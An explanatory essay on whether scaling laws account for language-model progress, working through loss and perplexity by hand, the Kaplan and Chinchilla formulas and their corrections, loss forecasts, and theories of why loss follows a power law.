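# Do scaling laws explain why language models keep improving?

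## The question and the terms it needs

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that relates a model's error in predicting text, called its loss, to the size of the model, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount of computation used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known early formulas, in which loss falls smoothly as all three quantities grow together.

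Over the same years, the models changed in a way that "smooth" does not seem to describe. In 2020 a large model could write fluent paragraphs. By 2026 models were proving open conjectures; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, had helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics before its release. The curve may explain these abilities, with proofs simply coming further along it than fluent paragraphs. Or the average may hide an important change, in which models somewhere along the curve acquired abilities or ways of working that earlier models lacked entirely.

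People close to the field disagree about how much the curve captures. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. He proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the proposal but objects that loss covers only one stage of training and so misses "at least half the picture".

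### From text to a trained model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

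A language model turns the input into probabilities through a long calculation. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are called parameters, or weights. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a "large" language model by how many parameters it has.

Pretraining sets the values of the model's parameters. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. Developers start with random parameters and feed the model a sequence of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the next token using only the tokens before it, and a formula scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the actual text slightly more probable, and the program makes the adjustment. According to the *International AI Safety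 Report 2026* (2026), this continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Whatever grammar and arithmetic the model learns, it learns because they help it predict text, since nobody writes their rules into it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these compute the prediction, and about four work out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

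Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

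Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. A longer chain uses more computation per answer, so what a model can do depends on how long its users let it work as well as on its training.

Capability here means what a model can do on a class of tasks, given a stated way of prompting it and a stated amount of computation per answer. Most of the evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This evidence is imperfect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before release often seem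 to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

### A loss worked out by hand

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate", which is short enough to carry the whole calculation through. Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the four actual words these illustrative probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability *p* | −ln *p* |
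|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The negative logarithm turns each probability into a penalty. Full confidence in the right token (*p* = 1) has a penalty of zero, and the penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The four penalties add up to 10.127, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.53. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same number.

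Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 12.6. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 12.6 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. No model can reach a loss of 0 on ordinary text, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. For example, "I really like" may be followed by "cheese" or by many other words.

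The same calculation also measures compression, which is why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent. Greene explains that, with logarithms to base 2, the penalty for a token is the smallest number of bits that can store it for a reader who has the same model. The chocolate sentence takes 14.6 bits by this method, compared with 184 bits when stored as 23 characters of eight bits each.

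Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise do well by memorising. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose. Loss also depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer split "chocolate" into two pieces, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.02 and the second a probability close to 1, the total penalty would stay at 10.13. The average would fall to 2.03 because the total would be divided by five tokens instead of four, even though the prediction would be no better. For this reason, among others, Don't Worry About the Vase warns against comparing figures across model families.

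Loss also depends on the kind of text being predicted. OpenAI's published figures, as Raschka notes, come from held-out program code, which tends to be more predictable than prose. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (2022) and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In perplexity, that is a drop from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. It is not obvious why such a small drop should accompany such a large change in what models can do.

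### Three questions in one

Whether scaling laws explain the improvement of language models is really three questions:

- Does loss fall as the law says when developers add parameters, data and compute?
- Does a model's loss fix what the model can do?
- Do the gains in ability come from new kinds of internal processing?

The question about loss is one of measurement and curve fitting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that the original scaling laws concern predictive accuracy on text from the same distribution as the training text. The formulas do not include performance on exams, programming or proofs. The question about capability is whether two models with equal loss must have equal abilities, and so whether researchers could infer a future model's abilities from its predicted loss. The question about mechanism concerns the parts and operations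 inside a model that together produce a behaviour. A newer model may use the same ones as its predecessor, only more reliably, or it may use different ones.

One can accept the law and still deny that loss determines capability. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04 and leaves the other three words unchanged. Its total penalty falls by ln 2, or 0.693, and its loss falls from 2.53 to 2.36. Another model doubles the probability of "really" instead, from 0.05 to 0.10, and its loss also falls to 2.36. If the law predicted a loss of 2.36, both models would fit it, even though the first got better at predicting what people like and the second got better at predicting adverbs.

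A real test set has hundreds of millions of tokens, which leaves far more room for such differences. Tokens that require arithmetic or following a proof may make up a tiny share of it, so a large gain on them barely changes the average. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averaging over tokens hides information about particular tasks. Performance on some tasks may level off or get worse with scale while the average follows a smooth curve.

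Even at a single token, loss does not fully determine what a model will write. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that loss ignores how the correct token ranks against the wrong ones. In the example, "like" had a probability of 0.40, so the penalty is 0.916 whatever the probabilities of the other tokens. A program that always picks the most probable token will write "like" if its closest competitor, "love", has a probability of 0.30, but will write "love" if that probability is 0.45.

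Kaplan (2026), who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Pachocki, chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity either. Two systems built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss by definition, even if only one of them was trained for months on mathematics problems and has an hour to reason about each.

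The definition of loss permits these possibilities, but only experiments can show what happens in practice. When developers train similar models on similar text, the gains may come in much the same order each time. Loss would then be a good guide to the abilities of base models, although its definition does not guarantee this.

Loss can also fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. For example, a body of text might call for 1,000 separate skills, each needed for one token in a thousand. On the tokens that need a given skill, a model without it has an average loss of 3, and a model with it has a loss of 1. If each skill appears abruptly, gaining one lowers the overall loss by 2/1,000, or 0.002, too little to stand out on most charts. If the skills appear at model sizes spread over a wide range, the overall loss slopes gently from 3 to 1, though no single skill improved gradually.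 Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility, writing that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared loss to the total output of an economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

Conversely, performance can leap with nothing new behind it. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* borrows an example from chip manufacture, where a product passes through hundreds or thousands of successive steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, 36.8% of the products come out sound. At 99.99% per step, about 90% do. The same arithmetic applies to an answer of 1,000 tokens in which every token has to be right. The penalty per token falls by less than a thousandth of a nat, from about 0.0010 to 0.0001, but the model goes from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. This calculation assumes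 that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the answer, so it would not exactly fit a model that catches its own mistakes.

An abrupt gain in capability is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism, and a steady score is equally weak evidence that the mechanism has stayed the same. For example, a model could add two whole numbers below 100 by storing the answers to all 10,000 possible sums, or by adding digit by digit and carrying. Both methods score 100% on a test of these sums, so the score would not change if the model switched from one to the other during training. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test the model on larger numbers or examine the calculation inside it.

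## What a scaling law states

A power law is a relation in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. For a loss *L* and an input *x*, such as the number of parameters, it has the form *L* = *k*/*x*^α, where *k* and the exponent α are constants. Taking logarithms gives log *L* = log *k* − α log *x*. A power law is therefore a straight line with slope −α on a chart with two logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply the quantity by the same factor.

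The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size, *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³/*N*)^0.076, gives these values:

| Parameters *N* | log₁₀ *N* | Loss *L* | log₁₀ *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7 | 3.37 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 8 | 2.83 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2.38 | 0.376 |

Each tenfold rise in parameters lowers the loss by 16%, so the absolute drop shrinks each time (0.54, then 0.45). The last column falls by 0.076 at every step, which is the exponent. Anyone who has measured the first two rows can extend the line to predict the third, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a real model will match the prediction.

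### The first measured exponents

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls with training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They shuffled each training set and cut it into pieces, each about twice the size of the last. On each piece they trained models of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time.

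All four fields produced power laws. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was 0.0656, so doubling the training text cut the loss by about 4%. The exponent was about 0.094 for models that predict the next character and about 0.128 for translation. Earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, and an exponent of 0.5 would mean that each doubling cut the error by 29%. Hestness and colleagues also found that two different designs of word model had almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the loss at every data size but didn't make it fall faster as data was added.

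"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" describes a straight line on a log-log plot of error against training data, which should flatten at both ends. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With enough data, its error should approach a minimum that no model can get below. The paper's experiments on real tasks never reached that second flat stretch.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and varied three inputs. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. Their datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to 23 billion.

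| Input | Exponent | Effect of ten times more | What must not be in short supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | loss falls 16% | data and training time |
| Tokens of text | 0.095 | loss falls 20% | parameters |
| Training compute | 0.050 | loss falls 11% | data, with model size chosen to suit the budget |

The last column matters because a shortage of one input limits the benefit of increasing the others. Under the formula for data, the loss on the smallest dataset could not fall below about 4.05, even with unlimited parameters. The model's shape mattered far less than these inputs. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

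Under these formulas, the loss approaches zero as the inputs grow, which cannot happen with real text. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually", but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

### The Chinchilla formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that includes the floor:

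*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

*E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large *N* and *D* become. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of the text itself, which would limit even an ideal predictor. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that a limited number of parameters would cause even with perfect training. *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. Only the second and third terms are power laws. Because *E* is constant, the curve of total loss on logarithmic axes is nearly straight at first and then bends towards the horizontal.

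DeepMind had two models on which to try the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Chinchilla, which gave the law its usual name, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The two cost about the same to train, since a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text roughly cancel out. For Gopher, 280 billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 7,800, so the parameter term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052. The other entries follow in the same way:

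| Model | *E* | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with 10 times the parameters | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| Chinchilla with 10 times the text | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| Chinchilla with 10 times both | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its parameter term. It had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, so moving compute from parameters to text lowered the predicted loss without increasing total compute. Once trained, Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of a large mixed test collection. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of that test text. They put more weight on other tests, such as a set of exam questions in 57 subjects,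 where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The last three rows show that, by this formula, large increases in scale lower the loss only slightly. Ten times the parameters lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.045, and ten times the text lowers it by 0.078. Doing both takes a hundred times the compute and lowers it by 0.12. Increasing both tenfold again would take ten thousand times the original compute and lower the loss by only another 0.06.

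### Why two laws gave different advice

Because training compute depends on parameters times tokens, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Given ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, which means increasing both model size and text by a factor of about 3.2. Most large models of the time had followed the earlier advice, including one with 530 billion parameters that was trained on just 270 billion tokens.

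Hoffmann and colleagues tested part of the disagreement by training two models with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP each, one at the size their law recommended and one at the size the other law recommended. Their model, with 2.8 billion parameters, reached a lower loss than the other, which had 4.74 billion.

The cause of the disagreement took longer to find. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each training step. The learning rate normally shrinks over a run on a set schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run length. The loss partway through a long run is worse than it would be for a run that ended at that point and had its own schedule, and this distorts the comparison between more training and more parameters.

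Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation by reproducing the Kaplan result on two datasets and removing possible causes. They found that the shrinking learning rate was not essential. They traced the gap instead to the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and the failure to tune the training settings separately at each scale. Once they corrected these, their results closely matched the Chinchilla law.

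Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar result mainly by simulation. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial losses for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then counted parameters as Kaplan had, without embeddings. This gave an exponent close to 0.73. Embeddings are a large share of a small model's parameters, so excluding them bends the curve at the small end. The two laws described much the same behaviour, but differed because of how researchers counted parameters in small models and tuned those models.

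The Chinchilla constants also contained errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula to them. This gave *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The 2022 paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% on a typical dataset.

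The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Estimating it that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and they had a few hundred.

Correcting the fit removed a contradiction. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 because its other two methods of estimation recommended that. The refit also gives about 20. Putting both models through each version of the formula shows what the correction changes:

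| Constants | Irreducible loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The revised formula predicts nearly the same losses, but its floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is 0.12 higher. That is half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor under the original formula. Nobody has measured the floor for natural text. It is a constant chosen to make the curve fit the training runs, and runs with losses far above the floor estimate it only imprecisely.

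Leaving the floor out is still worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests the law with and without a floor on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Without a floor, the law predicted a loss half a nat too low for the largest model. Adding one cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% for a second set of Pythia models trained on text with duplicates removed.

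### Forecasts made before the result

A curve with five adjustable constants can fit many sets of points, so predicting the loss of a model far larger than any used in the fit is a harder test than matching existing results.

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, a power law in compute plus a floor, to models trained by the same method with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI says the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this on a chart, but doesn't give a figure for the error.

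Marin, a project that publishes its models and training code, also announced a loss forecast before a training run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes the model, which has 129 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 2.252. The final loss was slightly lower, so the model did better than expected and the forecast was slightly off. The run used about a sixth of Gopher's compute, so it is more notable for its openness than for its scale.

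Forecasts like these are the best evidence that the law holds beyond the data it was fitted to. But they are forecasts of loss, and forecasts of benchmark scores have been less consistently accurate.

### What has to stay the same

The fitted constants are specific to one training method and one kind of text. The law may not hold for models that differ from those in the fit in more than scale.

A scaling law applies to a fixed training method. Changing the method can change the slope of the line, although Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs only shifted it. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies models that gain layers during training and finds a better exponent than for ordinary training. At 10²⁰ FLOP, ordinary training needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The fitted curves give a factor of 1.8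 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a run of that size matched its curve's prediction. Extended to 10²⁵ FLOP, the curves give a factor of 2.7. A developer who changes the method while scaling up moves to a different curve, and the old constants no longer apply.

A fixed method uses the same rule for choosing settings at every size, but the settings themselves can change. In Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of its smaller models, the learning rate includes a factor of (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3, where *T* is the number of training tokens. With ten times as many tokens, this factor halves the learning rate.

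The kind of text has to be fixed too. The advice to grow parameters and data together holds fairly well across kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on a web collection and on program code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size. The level of the curve varies more. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) compares training on natural text alone with training on a mixture that includes rewritten versions of it. The best mixture lowered the fitted floor by about 0.08 bits per byte of text. A change of training text could not move the floor if it came only from the unpredictability of the test text, so the fitted *E* must also include some loss that comes from the choice of training data. This loss is called "irreducible" because adding more text of the same kind would not reduce it, though a different mixture might.

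The size of that effect is uncertain. According to one fit, once the budget passed 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained only on natural text could no longer catch up, no matter how much more natural text it had. A fit to a slightly different set of runs put that threshold at 1.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 200 times lower. No run in the study used more than 10²² FLOP.

### Repeated text and bends in the line

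The training runs behind the Chinchilla formula used each token at most once. The formula treats all *D* tokens as new and has no term for repetition. Suppose a developer trains a model of Gopher's size on the same 300 billion tokens four times and enters 1.2 trillion for *D*. The formula then predicts that the loss will fall by 0.08, as if the extra 900 billion tokens were new. But a model can start to memorise repeated text, and its loss on held-out text can then rise while its loss on the training text keeps falling.

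Adding parameters can make a model worse when it has too little training data. The Chinchilla formula cannot describe this penalty, because in it a larger *N* always lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues measured the penalty and found that it depended on the ratio of *N*^0.74 to *D*, so a model eight times larger needed about five times as much text to avoid it.

The formula also fails when there is hardly any training text. For a model trained on a single token, it gives a loss of more than 410, whereas assigning equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

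Some curves also bend in the middle. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a formula for these cases that, on logarithmic axes, consists of several nearly straight segments joined smoothly. It is intended mainly for scores on particular tasks, but some losses also require it, including the loss of models trained to do multi-digit arithmetic. Each extra bend adds constants to fit, and runs that all lie before a bend may contain little sign that it is coming.

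### Why the settings have to be tuned

A scaling law describes the lowest loss that a method can reach at each scale, so the researcher has to find settings that reach it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much searching this takes. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256.

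Small models were the hardest to tune. About 8% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. This fits Porian and colleagues' diagnosis of the Kaplan law, which was based mostly on small runs. Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law, although counting was central to Pearce and Song's explanation. The two results are compatible if a change in counting barely affects the predicted loss but shifts the recommended model size, which is more sensitive.

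The need for tuning could make the law impossible to refute, if researchers dismiss every model above the line as badly trained. When the larger models of Hestness and colleagues began to drift above the line, the team took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which closed much of the gap. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* likewise limits the law to "properly-trained" models. Forecasts made in advance largely solve this problem, because the developer commits to a number and a method before seeing the loss. A developer who misses the forecast can still blame the settings, but anyone who relied on the forecast still had the wrong number.

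### The cost of a lower loss

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the curves that made scaling attractive also show how much compute it requires. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 for compute, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Developers could still find scaling worth the money, because they started with plenty of room to increase spending and the result might be extremely valuable.

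Ord's figure of a million times the compute is correct for the formula he uses, but it depends on which quantity is halved. In his example, loss falls from 6 to 3, which means perplexity falls from about 403 equally likely tokens to about 20. The figure also depends on whether the floor is included. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that halving "the amount of this error that's remaining" takes a million times the compute. If the remaining error is only the loss above the floor, the Chinchilla formula gives a much smaller figure. When compute is divided optimally between parameters and text, the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). This exponent is 0.154 with the published constants and 0.178 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues, so halving that loss takes about 90 or 50 times the compute, respectively.

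No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss under either set of constants, because most of that loss is irreducible. Ord's conclusion about rising compute requirements holds on all of these measures, because each equal proportional gain multiplies the compute required. The loss curve doesn't show how much a given gain is worth.

### Whether the form holds at today's scale

The most direct recent test is of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model that uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Microsoft fitted its loss with *L*(*C*) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (*C*/10²²)^−0.177, again a floor plus a power law. The formula gives a loss of about 1.12 at 10²² FLOP, 0.89 at 10²⁴ and 0.78 at 10²⁶. The exponent is almost the same as the 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla law, but the models, text and training methods differ, so the similarity may be partly luck.

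*Universal scaling law* (2026) uses Microsoft's smaller models to forecast the large model's loss over a roughly 130-fold range of compute. The average error was 0.34%, and the forecast of the final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value. This is less impressive than it sounds because the fit included the first 3 of the large model's 95 recorded losses, so the forecast did not rest on the small models alone. The errors also look smaller because they are percentages of the total loss, most of which is the irreducible floor.

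Even so, the result extends the law well past Chinchilla's range and to training on repeated text, which the original formula excluded. Microsoft matched the amount of repetition across these models, so repetition became part of the fixed method and the runs again followed a smooth law.

The exact formula is less certain than the general shape. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and text, with one in which the two interact, as in Kaplan's. The formulas had similar errors in distant extrapolation when fitted to a full grid of runs (2.46 and 2.32), but with a smaller, L-shaped selection of runs, the error was 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula and 1.57 for the other. Two formulas can fit a developer's existing models about equally well and still give different predictions for the next one.

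OpenAI's recent figures are not enough to choose between such formulas. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of the company's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka takes the same figures as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau. However, those trends plot loss against release date, while a scaling law relates loss to compute with the method held fixed. Loss could have fallen faster because OpenAI increased compute more quickly or because it found a method that reaches a lower loss with the same compute, and release dates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

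## Theories of why loss follows a power law

The fits show that loss falls as a power law towards a floor, but they don't explain why. An exponential curve would also fall smoothly and level off, and the definition of loss doesn't rule one out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three distinct explanations and describes the causes as "poorly understood". Researchers have since proposed others. The theories differ on what a larger model gains: finer detail, additional skills, less interference among the things it stores, or better retention of rare examples. Only some of these would give a larger model abilities that a smaller one lacks entirely.

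### Finer detail on a data manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the geometry of data. Data often have far fewer independent ways of varying than their size suggests. Photographs of a teapot on a turntable contain millions of pixel values, but only the teapot's angle changes, so the photographs lie along a one-dimensional curve. Such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension *d* is the number of independent directions along it.

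Suppose a network with *N* parameters approximates a smooth function on a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 by dividing the cube into small cells of side *s* and using a separate linear approximation in each. There are 1/*s*^*d* cells, so if each takes a fixed number of parameters, *s* is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). A linear approximation ignores curvature, so its error is proportional to *s*². The loss above the floor grows with the square of the error when the error is small, so it is proportional to *s*⁴, or *N*^(−4/*d*).

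In two dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes four times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth. In 20 dimensions, the same improvement takes about a million times (2²⁰) as many. Data with many dimensions therefore give a small exponent. The power law also holds over a wide range of model sizes, because even a modest gain in detail takes a huge increase in parameters.

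*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to training data. As the number of examples *D* grows, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*), so the model has smaller gaps to fill. If either data or model size stays fixed while the other becomes very large, the loss instead approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. Developers of language models usually increase both data and model size, so the dimension of the data should matter.

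Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory with "teacher" networks, which had random parameters and between 2 and 19 active inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, and estimated the dimension separately, using the distances between points in the students' final hidden layer. The estimated dimension was close to 4/α, as predicted. A harder test used the sum of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six. A network can learn the two functions separately, so the exponent should depend on the larger function and not on the total of nine inputs, and the experiment confirmed this.

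The result for language was less clear. The measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The theory gives only a minimum exponent, because some functions are simpler than their dimension suggests. With 90 dimensions the minimum is 0.044, so 0.076 is consistent with the theory but well above the minimum. Estimates of dimension are also unreliable above about 20, and within a single passage of text the estimate was only about 7. Bahri and colleagues likewise found the relation "less clear" on standard image datasets than in teacher-student experiments.

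If this account is right, a larger model makes the same kind of approximation in finer detail, and no new skill has to appear at any size.

### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces. They call these pieces quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure for adding numbers. The model rests on three hypotheses:

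1. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends on which quanta it has learned.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. The *k*th most common has a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1).

A small example shows how the total loss becomes smooth. Suppose that half of all tokens call for the most common skill, a sixth for the next, a twelfth for the third and, in general, 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) for skill *k*. These shares add up to 1. Once a model has the first *n* skills, the share of tokens that call for a skill it lacks is 1/(*n* + 1). Let the average loss on a token be 3 without the right skill and 1 with it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 skills. The overall loss is then 1 + 2/(*n* + 1):

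| Skills learned | Share of tokens whose skill is missing | Overall loss | Drop due to the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1.2 | 0.022 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | 1.002 | 0.000002 |

After the first few skills, the excess loss above the floor of 1 is almost inversely proportional to the number of skills, which makes it very nearly a power law with an exponent of 1. Between 99 and 999 skills, for example, it falls from 0.02 to 0.002. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls with model size at the same exponent.

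When the model gains the 99th skill, its loss on the tokens that require that skill drops at once from 3 to 1. Only one token in 9,900 requires it, so the overall loss falls by just 0.0002. The overall loss curve looks smooth even though it consists entirely of sudden drops like this one, so a smooth curve is not evidence that a model acquired its skills gradually.

The power law comes from the assumed long tail of rare skills, not from the assumption that each skill is learned suddenly. If all skills were equally common, the loss would fall in proportion to the number learned and stop falling once none were left. If the model learned each skill gradually over a narrow range of sizes, the long tail would still produce much the same curve. A matching exponent can therefore support the hypothesis about how common the skills are, but it is hardly a test of whether they are all-or-nothing.

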